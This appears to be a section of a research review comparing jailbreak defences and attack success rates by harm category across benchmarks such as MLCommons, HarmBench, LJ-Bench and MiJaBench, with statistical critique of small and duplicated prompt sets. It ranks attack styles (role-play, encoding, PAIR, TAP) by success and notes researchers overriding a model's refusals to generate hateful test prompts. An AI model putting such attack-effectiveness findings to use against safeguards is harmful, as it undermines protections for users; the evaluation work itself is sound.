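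Luo and Han tested combinations of defences. Their most secure combination uses two filters before the model, a safety reminder in the prompt, and three filters after the model. It cut ASRs by an average of 97% in relative terms on two older models. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, their three recommended combinations cut ASRs by 85% to 100% on HarmBench's 200 requests. The combinations also blocked between 1.2% and 8.0% of 250 harmless requests from XSTest, none of which the models had refused without the defences. These rates can't be compared directly with pruning's 46%, because XSTest and JailbreakBench contain different requests. Luo and Han's results still suggest that a team should try filters before it alters the weights, at least if it controls the software around the model.

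How well filters and prompt changes work also depends on the kind of attack. In Pratap and colleagues' study, which drew fluent, ordinary-sounding jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, a perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 tests. A monitor that watches whole conversations missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, a perplexity filter cut the ASR of GCG, which uses strings of odd characters, from 58% to 3%.

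A defence that does well in one study can do much worse in another. ICD ranked second of 29 defences in Chen and colleagues' tests, where it lowered the average ASR by about 70% in relative terms. Luo and Han also used Vicuna but found a reduction of only 12%. They had picked five especially effective attacks, allowed each between 5 and 80 tries per request, and counted an attack as successful if any try worked. The safety instruction that Si and colleagues tested also looks much weaker elsewhere. PAIR succeeded against it 8% of the time in their tests on Mistral-7B and 44% of the time in Chen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna. Differences this large are a good reason to distrust any ranking of pruning and DPO based on one model and one DPO run.

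## How results differ between discrimination, violence, privacy and other harms

In the MLCommons benchmark, language models refuse plain requests for help with violent crime more reliably than plain requests for hateful text, private details or sexual content. Jailbreak attacks remove most of this difference. The benchmark has only 24 seed prompts per category, and an older test with many more prompts ranks some of the same harms in a different order.

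### The MLCommons results by harm

Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Three are small (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five are large (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). They chose the models by download count, with at most one per developer in each size class.

Each model received 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 harms, first plain and then rewritten by 12 attacks. Maple and colleagues excluded one attack from the analysis because of a limitation in the judge. Across the eight models, each harm therefore has 24 × 8 = 192 responses to plain requests and about 192 × 11 = 2,112 responses under the remaining 11 attacks. The published percentages for plain requests all correspond to whole numbers out of 192.

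| Harm | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 (1.56%) | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 (3.65%) | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 (8.85%) | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 (7.29%) | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 (5.21%) | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 27 (14.06%) | 22.66% | 8.60 |
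| Defamation | 22 (11.46%) | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Hate | 34 (17.71%) | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 (17.71%) | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 (14.06%) | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Sexual content | 39 (20.31%) | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| **All** | **234 of 2,112 (11.08%)** | **18.65%** | **7.57** |

These rates don't describe typical requests in each category, because of how Maple and colleagues chose the seed prompts. They tested about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models and kept only those that at least two models answered unsafely. From these they took the 75 in each category that the most models had answered safely, and two reviewers chose 24 that were short, direct and easy to rewrite. A category whose requests models almost always refuse is therefore represented by the few they sometimes answer. This probably makes the categories look more alike than they would in a random sample.

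The definition of a violation also differs between harms. For hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content, the text itself is the harm, so a complete hateful speech can count as a violation without containing any instructions. Models gave unsafe answers to 156 of 960 plain requests (16.3%) across these five harms, compared with 78 of 1,152 (6.8%) across the other six. Models may be more likely to produce harmful text than harmful instructions, but some of the difference could come from how violations are counted.

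### Which differences are larger than chance

The 192 responses for each harm come from only 24 requests, and a request that one model answers is more likely to get an answer from another. Suppose responses to the same seed have a correlation of 0.2. By the design-effect formula, the 192 plain responses then carry as much information as 80 independent ones, and the 2,112 attacked responses as much as about 115. Wilson intervals based on those numbers are wide:

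| Harm | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% (0.3% to 7.2%) | 16.7% (11.0% to 24.5%) |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.6% (1.2% to 10.3%) | 17.9% (11.9% to 25.9%) |
| Hate | 17.7% (10.9% to 27.5%) | 21.8% (15.2% to 30.2%) |
| Privacy | 17.7% (10.9% to 27.5%) | 20.6% (14.2% to 28.9%) |
| Sexual content | 20.3% (13.0% to 30.4%) | 17.7% (11.8% to 25.7%) |

The intervals cover only uncertainty from the choice of seeds. They don't account for the choice of these eight models and 11 attacks, or for errors by the judge, which wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a human-labelled sample.

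On plain requests, the models complied clearly less often for violent crimes than for hate, privacy and sexual content. These differences remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 55 pairs of harms. The exact rate for violent crimes is sensitive to small changes because it rests on three compliant responses. If four of the eight models had each complied with one more seed, the rate would have been 3.6% instead of 1.6%.

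The harms cannot be reliably ranked under attack. The widest gap between two harms is 7.9 points, from 14.8% for child sexual exploitation to 22.7% for intellectual property, and its standard error is 5.1 points if responses to the same seed have a correlation of 0.2. Even without a correction for picking the most extreme pair, the gap would be significant only if the correlation were below about 0.12. A single test of whether all 11 harms share the same rate would detect a difference only if the correlation were below about 0.045. The true correlation could be that low, because the responses to each seed come from different models and different attacks, but Maple and colleagues do not publish results by seed, so readers cannot check.

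When each harm is tested alone, the increase from plain to attacked requests is significant for violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation. Only the first two remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 11 tests. The interval for violent crimes is an increase of roughly 8 to 22 points. For privacy, it runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 14, and for hate from a fall of 7 to a rise of 15. The drop for sexual content could also easily be due to chance.

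Attacks may do more damage for violent crimes than for privacy, but this is less certain. The gap between plain and attacked results is 12.2 points larger for violent crimes, with a standard error of 6.8 (p ≈ 0.07). These calculations treat the plain and attacked results as separate samples, although they share seeds. Comparing them seed by seed would probably be more precise and might well confirm the difference.

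Maple and colleagues decided to publish category results for individual models only with margins of error, then withheld those results because they could not calculate adequate margins. They plan to draw more seeds, and more systematically, for the next version.

### Why a high starting rate makes the gap look better

A model that complied with every plain request would have an unsafe rate of 100% before any attack, so its Resilience Gap could not be above zero and it would look perfectly resilient by this measure. For the same reason, the gap has less room to grow for harms with a high starting rate.

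One way to correct for this is to divide the gap by the share of plain requests that the models answered safely. By this measure, the attacks reduced safe responses by 15.3% for violent crimes (15.11 / 98.44), 14.7% for indiscriminate weapons, 5.0% for hate and 3.5% for privacy. The correction leaves all 11 harms in the same order, so limited room for the unsafe rate to rise explains little of the difference between them. Even for sexual content, which started at 20.3%, the rate could have risen by almost 80 points.

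A better explanation is that rates under attack end up close together wherever they start. When every harm finishes at around 18%, the gap is roughly 18 minus the starting rate. Across the 11 harms, the gap and the starting rate correlate at −0.91. The Resilience Gap by harm therefore mostly reflects which plain requests the models refuse. It is still useful for measuring how much of the failure rate the attacks caused. But about a fifth of the attacked privacy requests succeeded, so the small gap for privacy doesn't mean that privacy is well protected.

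Attacks can also make a harmful request less likely to succeed. The model may fail to decode the request, or it may detect the disguise and refuse a request it would have answered if asked plainly. For sexual content, the attacks on average prevented slightly more unsafe answers than they caused. A real attacker would ask plainly in such cases, so the average rate of unsafe answers under attack can understate the danger for harms that models don't reliably refuse.

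The gap also differs greatly between models, which the pooled figures don't show. The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points, and the average over all eight was 7.57. The five large models must therefore have averaged about (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5, or −0.5 points. Three of them (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. The small models account for all of the net increase, so the gaps by harm category may be weak evidence about large models.

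Maple and colleagues used one of those small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to help choose the attack settings, and one attack used nearly the same model to write its prompts. They acknowledge that this may have inflated Qwen's gap.

### The attack matters more than the harm

Attack success rates vary by 7.9 percentage points across harm categories, compared with 23.7 points across attack categories. Role-play and templates succeeded most often, at 35.7%, followed by attacks that put the request inside a structured format, at 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct instructions to override the rules, and two kinds of small alteration to the text each succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

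Chance in the choice of seeds cannot explain this difference. Each attack was applied to all 264 seeds, so its rate is much more precise than the rate for a single harm. With the same correlation of 0.2, the 21-point difference between role-play and the best of the four weaker categories has a standard error of about 2 points. However, the 11 attacks are spread over seven categories, so most contain only one or two. The result is strong evidence about these attacks, but weaker evidence about role-play or encoding in general.

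Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when they give the model an apparently legitimate reason to answer or a form to fill in than when they only change how the request looks. They also warn that a more capable model could be more vulnerable to encoded requests because it is better able to follow them.

A comparison of defences by harm category must use the same mix of attacks in every category. If a team tests privacy mostly with role-play and violence mostly with encoding, privacy could look 20 points worse because of the attacks used. In their DPO experiments, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also found more variation between attack styles than between topics, which supports keeping the mix constant.

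### One model in three versions and 22 categories

MLCommons compares different models, whereas Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, compared three versions of the same model, WildGuard, an open filter built on Mistral-7B. The first was the original, and they fine-tuned the second on 2,000 harmless instructions, as a company might do to adapt a filter to its own field. The third had the same training with an added defence, a penalty for changes that blur the model's internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

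They then gave each version requests from four benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. They call the failure rate an attack success rate (ASR), although they describe no jailbreak attacks and seem to have used the benchmark requests unchanged. Overall, the rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and was 3.6% with the defence.

The category table doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but we can infer it from the percentages. In the six HarmBench and six StrongREJECT categories, every figure is a multiple of 6.25% (rounded to 6.2%, 12.5%, 18.8% and so on), which fits 16 prompts per category. In the ten JailbreakBench categories, every figure is a multiple of 10%, which fits ten prompts per category. Converting the percentages to counts and adding them up gives exactly the published rate for each benchmark in all three versions, which confirms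 these sizes. For HarmBench, for example, the counts are 6, 9 and 2 out of 96, or 6.2%, 9.4% and 2.1%.

| Category | Prompts | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and hacking | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Illegal goods and services | 16 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Hate, harassment and discrimination (StrongREJECT) | 16 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Harassment and discrimination (JailbreakBench) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
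| Violence | 16 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Physical harm | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Privacy | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All 22 categories | 292 | 22 | 40 | 9 |

The increase for malware, from 10% to 40%, is the largest in percentage points, and Hossain and colleagues list it first among the sharpest increases. It is a net change of three prompts. If fine-tuning caused three new failures and fixed none, McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.25. If it caused four and fixed the one original failure, p = 0.375. The 19-point increases for hate and for illegal goods are also net changes of three prompts each, so their p-values cannot be below 0.25.

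No category shows a statistically significant difference between any two of the three versions. The closest is illegal goods, where the defended version failed on one prompt and the fine-tuned version on six. If all five changes favoured the defended version, p would be 0.0625.

Even so, the overall deterioration is well established. AdvBench, the fourth benchmark, adds 100 uncategorised prompts, bringing the total to 392. The original WildGuard failed on 36 of these and the fine-tuned version on 67. A paired test gives p ≈ 0.002 even in the least favourable case, where the two versions failed on completely different prompts. The study can therefore show that fine-tuning weakened WildGuard, but not which harms it affected most.

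Hossain and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results for individual categories. They write that fine-tuning raised the rate in 14 categories, but their table shows a rise in 11, a fall in two and no change in nine. The rate for chemical and biological harms rose only from 0% to 6.2%, a difference of one prompt, and they suggest that WildGuard's original training covered these harms better. They attribute the defended version's 10% rate for physical harm, one failure in ten prompts, to a lack of such prompts in the data used for the defence. That may be true, but a single failure could also be due to chance.

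Two categories in the table, from different benchmarks, cover discrimination, but their results differ. In one, the fine-tuned version had three failures and the original had none. In the other, there was no change. The underlying increase in failures could be the same in both categories or different. A reader who saw only one of the benchmarks could be misled about discrimination.

The defended version's low ASR may come partly from unclear outputs rather than correct detection. In a separate test on 20 harmful prompts, it clearly refused 20%, gave harmful help on none, and did neither on the remaining 80%. The corresponding figures for the original version were 35%, 0% and 65%. Hossain and colleagues also report no false-alarm rate on harmless requests for WildGuard.

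### Seventy-six types of crime

A finer division of harms can reveal weaknesses that broad categories hide, but it leaves fewer prompts in each category. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 630 questions covering 76 types of crime, mostly taken from Californian law and grouped into crimes against people, property, society and animals. The paper tests 16 models with up to ten methods, including asking plainly. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored each answer from 1 (no useful help) to 5 (highly detailed and harmful). The results are average scores, so they can't be compared directly with attack success rates.

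The order of the four groups differed between model families. With Google's Gemini models, crimes against property scored highest under most attacks, and crimes against people and animals usually scored lowest. With the most vulnerable open models, crimes against people and property scored high, while crimes against society and animals scored lower. These results don't support the general claim in the paper's summary that models are more susceptible to attacks involving societal harm than to those that directly affect individuals.

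Strong attacks removed most of the differences between the four groups. The rewriting attacks PAIR and TAP brought the score to at least 4.5 out of 5 in every group for every Gemini and GPT model, except for crimes against animals with GPT-4o-mini (4.2). With scores this close to the maximum, the test can hardly distinguish between harms. Differences also narrowed in the MLCommons results, but the rates converged at around 18% rather than near the top of the scale.

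Tseng and colleagues highlight the category of false imprisonment and human trafficking, where GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged the full 5 points under PAIR, TAP and an attack based on persuasive wording. However, their list has only two questions in that category. If half of all answers scored 5 regardless of the type of crime, a category with two questions would have a one in four chance of a perfect average under a single attack, compared with about one in a thousand for a category with ten. Any ranking of the 76 types of crime by average score will therefore tend to put the smallest categories at the top and bottom.

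The result for embezzlement is more credible because the category has ten questions and ranked among the highest-scoring crimes under five different attacks. This shows that the result isn't specific to one attack, though the five attacks aren't independent confirmations because they all use the same ten questions.

Tseng and colleagues also report that crimes missing from earlier benchmarks score higher than familiar ones. If so, safety training would protect mainly against the harms that developers already test. The evidence is thin, though. The comparison uses three new types of crime, while their table lists 14 that are absent from five earlier benchmarks. They also describe human trafficking as new, but another of their tables shows one question about it in JailbreakBench and three in HarmBench. The new questions may also be milder or closer to general knowledge, in which case models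 would answer them more readily whether or not developers had trained on them.

### Whether any order recurs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, which helps to separate real differences between harms from chance. In *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks*, they put 1,525 questions to 13 models, both without an attack and under ten attacks. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who compared 29 defences.) The questions cover 12 types of harm, with 50 to 325 questions for each type.

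Discrimination had the lowest average ASR of the 12 harms, at 7.5%, compared with 22.2% for illegal activities. This difference is far too large to be chance, since it would be almost five times its standard error even if each of the 175 questions on discrimination and the 325 on illegal activities were counted only once. Discrimination also had the lowest ASR for 12 of the 13 models.

In the MLCommons results, by contrast, hate has the second-highest rate under attack. The comparison below leaves out the WildGuard counts because they are too small to rank harms.

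| Harm | Chen, Liu and colleagues: plain → attacked | Maple and colleagues: plain → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and stereotypes | 3.8% → 7.5% | no separate category |
| Hate speech | 7.2% → 12.8% | 17.7% → 21.8% |
| Privacy | 5.7% → 11.5% | 17.7% → 20.6% |
| Illegal activities, non-violent crimes | 22.2% → 22.2% | 8.9% → 20.5% |
| Violent crimes | no separate category | 1.6% → 16.7% |
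| Sexual or adult content | 38.6% → 20.7% | 20.3% → 17.7% |
| Average of all harms | 20.6% → 16.8% | 11.1% → 18.7% |

On plain requests, hate speech and privacy are well below average in the older test and well above it in the newer one. The tests used different models, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since discrimination came last for nearly every model in the older test. Differences in the questions and in the definition of a harmful answer probably matter more. Discrimination can include both asking a model for its opinion of a social group and asking it to write a hateful speech, and models may handle these requests quite differently.

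Sexual content gives the most consistent result. In both tests, it had the highest rate on plain requests, and its rate fell under attack. The fall in the MLCommons test could be chance, but the 18-point fall in the older test is unlikely to be. Developers may deliberately allow more sexual material than help with violence, so the pattern may reflect their policies as much as the strength of their safety training.

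In both tests, results also differed less between harms under attack. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' results, the gap between the highest and lowest harm shrank from 35 points to 15. The average ASR varied more between attacks (0.6% to 29.2%) and between models (5.5% to 34.6%) than between harms. Mazeika and colleagues' HarmBench results are consistent with this, as average rates were similar across harms.

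Misinformation may be another recurring weakness, as the pruning results for Llama-2 Chat and Mistral-7B suggested. In the 2024 test, disinformation campaigns had the highest ASR of the 12 harms, though only narrowly. But WildGuard failed on only one of the 42 prompts in its three false-information categories before fine-tuning and two after, below its overall rate both times. MLCommons has no general category for misinformation, so its results for much newer models add no evidence.

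## Which harm categories the test sets leave thin

HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two widely used sets of harmful requests, have no privacy category. JailbreakBench has one, with only ten requests. Studies that rely on these sets can therefore show little about how well defences block privacy-related requests.

A test set can leave a harm thinly covered by omitting it, including only a few prompts about it, including many nearly identical prompts, or combining it with other harms under one label. Near-duplicates and broad labels are the hardest to notice because the category seems to have plenty of prompts.

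### What the sets contain

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced 313 prompts in six categories. People wrote some of them, language models wrote others, and the rest came from earlier sets. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) divides 440 requests equally among 44 topics. *SALAD-Bench* (2024) is far larger, with about 30,000 questions. The other sets all have fewer than 700 prompts:

| Test set | Prompts | Categories | Prompts per category |
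|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | None | Not applicable |
| HarmBench | 510 | 7 | 100 on copyright, about 68 on average in the others |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 6 | 50 to about 60 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 | 10 |
| SALAD-Bench | About 30,000 | 66 | About 450 on average |
| LJ-Bench | 630 | 76 | 2 to 20 |
| MLCommons jailbreak test | 264 | 11 | 24 |

JailbreakBench, SORRY-Bench and the MLCommons test give every category the same number of prompts by design, and StrongREJECT comes close by requiring at least 50 in each.

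AdvBench has no categories, so researchers who want results by harm have to add their own. (Tseng and colleagues credit it with five types of crime, but their description comes from an older dataset of the same name.) *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a study of a new defence, had a language model sort AdvBench's requests. It combined all 520 with JailbreakBench's 100, but 18 of JailbreakBench's requests came from AdvBench, so the combined set probably counts some requests twice.

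The older test sets remain in use in 2026. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT in their tests, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents HarmBench as a standard framework.

Studies often test on far fewer prompts than a set contains. HarmBench's 510 requests include 110 that involve images, 100 about copyright and 100 that come with extra context. Many text-only studies use the remaining 200. *StructTransform* (2025) used the 159 of these in HarmBench's official test split, an average of about 23 for each of the seven categories the paper says they cover. *RepIt* (2025), a study of controlling refusals on particular topics, reserved half of StrongREJECT for training and validation, which left 25 test prompts in each category that originally had 50.

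The sets also select prompts in opposite ways. StrongREJECT kept only prompts that the latest models from major providers refused, while MLCommons kept only those that some models answered unsafely. For this reason alone, a model's failure rate on plain requests could differ a lot between the two sets, even in categories with the same name and size.

### Missing and small categories

Coverage of discrimination, violence and privacy is uneven:

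| Test set | Discrimination or hate | Violence | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Only as harassment and bullying | No category | No category |
| StrongREJECT | 50 | At least 50 | No category |
| JailbreakBench | 10 | 10 (physical harm) | 10 |
| MLCommons jailbreak test | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| JailbreakV, as used in *RepIt* | 250 | 124 | 122 |

HarmBench may well contain violent requests under "illegal activities" or "general harm", but its category results can't show how a defence handles them. The pruning experiment by Hasan and colleagues, the best-known evidence that pruning protects against jailbreaks, has the same gap, because none of its five categories covers violence or privacy.

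The gaps are wider for specific offences. Tseng and colleagues sorted the prompts of five earlier test sets by hand and list 45 types of crime with three or fewer prompts in each set. Kidnapping has one prompt in AdvBench, one in HarmBench and none in JailbreakBench. Assault has none in AdvBench, one in HarmBench and two in JailbreakBench. A defence can therefore score well on "violence" without being tested on most kinds of violence.

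Some of these gaps matter little. The 45 types include horse racing and lottery offences, and few developers would delay a release over them. A missing category is a problem only if someone draws a conclusion that depends on it.

Rewriting existing prompts adds less information about a small category than the new prompt count suggests. *SORRY-Bench* adds 20 variations of each prompt in language and format, or 8,800 further prompts. Each topic then has 210 prompts but still only ten distinct requests. If responses to versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 11, and the 210 prompts carry about as much information as 19 independent ones.

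### Near-duplicates

AdvBench has 24 prompts about bombs, but Tseng and colleagues found that most of them differ by only a word or two. They also compared prompts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity between AdvBench's prompts on political campaigns reached 0.98, where 1 means identical embeddings. The highest similarity for that topic in LJ-Bench, their own set, was 0.71.

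If responses to the 24 bomb prompts had a correlation of 0.9, the prompts would together provide barely more information than one prompt, but they would still make up 4.6% of the overall score. A defence that only taught a model to refuse this one request could lower the ASR on AdvBench by more than four percentage points.

Chao and colleagues wrote JailbreakBench partly because, they say, many earlier sets contain duplicates or requests that no model could fulfil. They made sure that each of their own 100 requests was distinct. JailbreakBench has only ten privacy prompts, but they may therefore be more informative than a much longer list of paraphrases.

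A large test set can still be repetitive. BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers in 14 harm categories, has between 30,207 and about 330,000 pairs, depending on the version. A researcher who had worked with it told an interviewer that most of its sentences restated the same harmful actions.

### Different harms under one label

In JailbreakBench, the category for harassment and discrimination also covers violent content, and a request for a phishing email comes under privacy. Phishing involves stealing personal information, but a model could refuse to write a phishing email and still disclose somebody's address. The privacy category has only ten prompts, so a few phishing requests could change its result considerably.

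Hate speech is a broad category that can hide differences between the groups targeted. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) divides it by target group. Its benchmark, MiJaBench, has 43,961 jailbreak prompts aimed at 16 groups. Thirteen groups are covered in English and nine in Portuguese, with some in both. Each group has 1,996 to 2,000 prompts per language.

Each prompt combines a hateful statement about one of the groups, drawn from two existing collections, with a fictional or everyday scenario and one of four attack styles. A large language model, Qwen-3-235B, wrote the final prompts. Each prompt went to 14 models, and a panel of three models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The panel agreed with human labels on 90.5% of 2,112 sampled answers.

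Brito and colleagues report a defence rate, which is 100% minus the ASR. These are the differences from the average defence rate, in percentage points, for groups that appear in both languages:

| Target of the hate speech | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
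| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The gaps within single models were larger, reaching 42 points between two groups. Qwen-3-32B defended against 16% of the English prompts overall, but against 31% of those about Black people and only 7% to 8% of those about people with mental or physical disabilities. On this model, a "hate speech" test about Black people would give an ASR of 69%, and one about disabled people 92% or 93%. This could partly explain why the tests by MLCommons and by Chen, Liu and colleagues ranked hate and discrimination so differently. It also means a category with 10 or 24 prompts can't represent 16 groups well.

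Chance can't explain the largest gaps, because with about 2,000 prompts per group, the typical confidence interval is only about 2.2 points either way. But for 56 of the 182 English combinations of model and group, the interval includes zero, so the group may be no better or worse protected than the model's average. Brito and colleagues say that no difference changed sign when they resampled the prompts. This is hard to reconcile with those 56 intervals, because a 95% bootstrap interval that extends past zero normally means that at least 2.5% of the resamples had the opposite sign.

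It is less clear that the models' safety training causes the gaps. Brito and colleagues describe the attacks on different groups as identical, but they drew a separate set of hateful statements for each group. One of their published examples starts from a remark about the height of Asian people, and another from a claim that Muslims are taught to hate. If the statements about disabled people are milder on average, models may refuse them less often for that reason. A better test would change only the group's name within the same prompt. Brito and colleagues also used no harmless prompts, so some of the apparent protection for Black people could be a general reluctance to discuss race.

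They also claim that larger models distribute their protection less equally. The standard deviation in defence rates across groups rose from 0.4 points for the smallest Qwen model to 6.2 for the largest. But the smallest model defended against only 2% of prompts, which left almost no room for groups to differ. Relative to the average defence rate, the spread roughly doubled, from about 0.2 to 0.4, compared with a fifteenfold increase in points.

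The style of attack again mattered more than the group targeted. Across all models, the average defence rate in English ranged from about 7% for prompts that presented the hateful claim as a logical exercise to about 39% for prompts that encoded or reformatted it. MiJaBench uses the same mix of styles for every group, so these differences do not distort the comparison between groups.

### Pooled rates and category averages

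Unequal categories can change which defence looks better. Suppose a test set has 200 prompts on common harms and ten on privacy, and two defences give these results:

| | Common harms (200) | Privacy (10) | Pooled rate | Category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 10% (20 failures) | 80% (8 failures) | 13.3% | 45.0% |
| Defence B | 15% (30 failures) | 10% (1 failure) | 14.8% | 12.5% |

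The pooled rate divides all failures by all prompts, and A does slightly better. The category average gives both categories equal weight, and B does much better. Both are weighted averages of the same category rates:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Here r is the ASR in each category, and the weights w add up to 1. The pooled rate weights each category by its share of the prompts, while the category average gives each of the K categories a weight of 1/K.

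The two defences tie when privacy prompts make up 1/15, or 6.7%, of the test set. They make up 4.8% of this one, so A leads. With five more privacy prompts (15 instead of ten) and the same rates, they would make up 7.0% and B would lead.

A pooled rate predicts the success rate of real attacks on a system only if the test set has the same mix of harms as those attacks. JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench have equal quotas by design, and HarmBench's 100 copyright requests don't mean that a fifth of real misuse concerns copyright. A company with its own records could instead weight the categories by the shares it observes.

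None of these sets gives such shares for deployed systems in general. Collections of real attempts to jailbreak chatbots are limited substitutes. One team grouped users' attempts on a single social chatbot into six types of risk. Another ran competitions that produced more than two million conversations, but the organisers set the scenarios, so the mix of harms partly reflects their choices.

Weighting categories by their true frequency would still not be enough to compare defences if some failures do more damage than others. Suppose 2% of harmful requests concern privacy. A's weighted failure rate is 11.4% and B's is 14.9%, so A allows fewer failures. But suppose a privacy failure is five times as bad as any other. On a scale where 100 means every request causes a non-privacy failure, the expected harm is then 17.8 for A and 15.7 for B, which makes B the better choice.

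A category average is more useful for checking whether protection is even across harms, but it depends on how the test set divides them, and some divisions are odd. LJ-Bench has separate types for gambling, lotteries and horse racing but only one for homicide, so equal weights would give betting three times the weight of homicide. A category average is also less precise when one category is small. In the example, the standard error for defence A is about 6.4 points for the category average and 2.1 for the pooled rate, because half of the category average depends on ten prompts.

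For a decision about privacy, the privacy results are more informative than either average. If both defences faced the same ten prompts, B's advantage on privacy would be significant even in the least favourable case (p = 0.039). A's lead in the pooled rate is only three failures and could easily be chance. Reporting the two categories separately would have made the choice between defences much clearer than either overall figure does.

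### Why the gaps persist

Researchers often build test sets from older ones. The standard requests in HarmBench are modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition set, JailbreakBench borrows from all three, and StrongREJECT reuses prompts from several earlier collections. If the first sets had few or no prompts about a harm, the later ones are likely to have the same gap unless someone deliberately fills it.

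For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use datasets for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Those who reused datasets generally kept the original harm categories. Two had drawn requests from AdvBench, and another had adopted the 14 categories of BeaverTails.

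Some researchers had few datasets to choose from when they did their work. One chose a dataset because related papers used it, which made comparison with earlier work fairer. However, a team that adds privacy prompts to a standard set can no longer compare its overall score directly with published ones. It could keep the comparison by reporting results for the original set and the additions separately.

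Some gaps come from what researchers consider important. One interviewee chose mostly requests for illegal advice, which he called "most important and most straightforward", and gave less attention to fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how they were labelled. A third, building a dataset about stigmas, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Each choice may be sensible for its own study, but later users of the dataset may not know about it.

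Automatic filters can also remove prompts about a kind of harm from a dataset. One interviewee kept only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as adversarial and that drew answers Llama Guard classed as harmful. If a filter has no label for a kind of harm, few prompts about it will pass, and the harm will look rare in the resulting dataset.

The interviews show how gaps arise, but not how common each cause is. Only 22 of the 76 people invited took part, of whom 15 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. Some interviews may be older than the publication date suggests, since one participant described the field as about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022. None of the 22 had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming, which means few of their projects had anyone likely to notice a missing legal or social harm.

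Researchers can misdescribe what a test set covers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe HarmBench's harms as "violence, hate, self-harm, etc.", but none of those three is a HarmBench category.

### Ways to fill the gaps

The easiest remedy is to borrow prompts from another set. The JailbreakV sample in *RepIt* has 122 privacy prompts, while JailbreakBench has ten. If a defence stopped attacks on all 122, the upper limit on its true ASR would be 3.0%, compared with 30.8% if it stopped attacks on all ten. Somebody still has to remove duplicates and check that the privacy category covers the same kinds of request in both sets. *RepIt* used only half of the sample for testing, which leaves 61 privacy prompts.

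People can write new prompts for harms that no existing set covers. For LJ-Bench, Tseng and colleagues wrote questions about how someone might prepare a crime, where and when it might happen, and how to increase its impact. They required each question to be specific, answerable from verifiable facts, and different from the others of its type. The questions are more varied than AdvBench's, but writing them is slow. The 630 questions average only eight for each type of crime, and the smallest types have two. Raising all 76 types to 100 questions would take 7,600, about 12 times as many. A team that cares about three harms would do better to write 100 good prompts for each.

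Language models can write prompts much faster than people, and writing *MiJaBench*'s 2,000 prompts per group by hand would have been impractical. But models tend to repeat themselves. For example, AdvBench, which Tseng and colleagues list as written by a language model, has 24 prompts about bombs. To reduce repetition, Brito and colleagues used varied starting statements and 8,400 different scenarios. They also had to override the writing model's refusals, because otherwise prompts would be hardest to generate for the harms a model refuses most reliably.

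People still need to check the output. In the Portuguese sample, reviewers judged that 863 of 864 prompts had harmful intent, but only 97% clearly targeted the intended group. An error rate of 3% matters little with 2,000 prompts per group. Relying on a single writing model is a bigger concern, because every prompt may share its habits, and a defence could learn to recognise the style instead of the harm. One interviewee used models for breadth and people for unusual cases, which seems a reasonable compromise.

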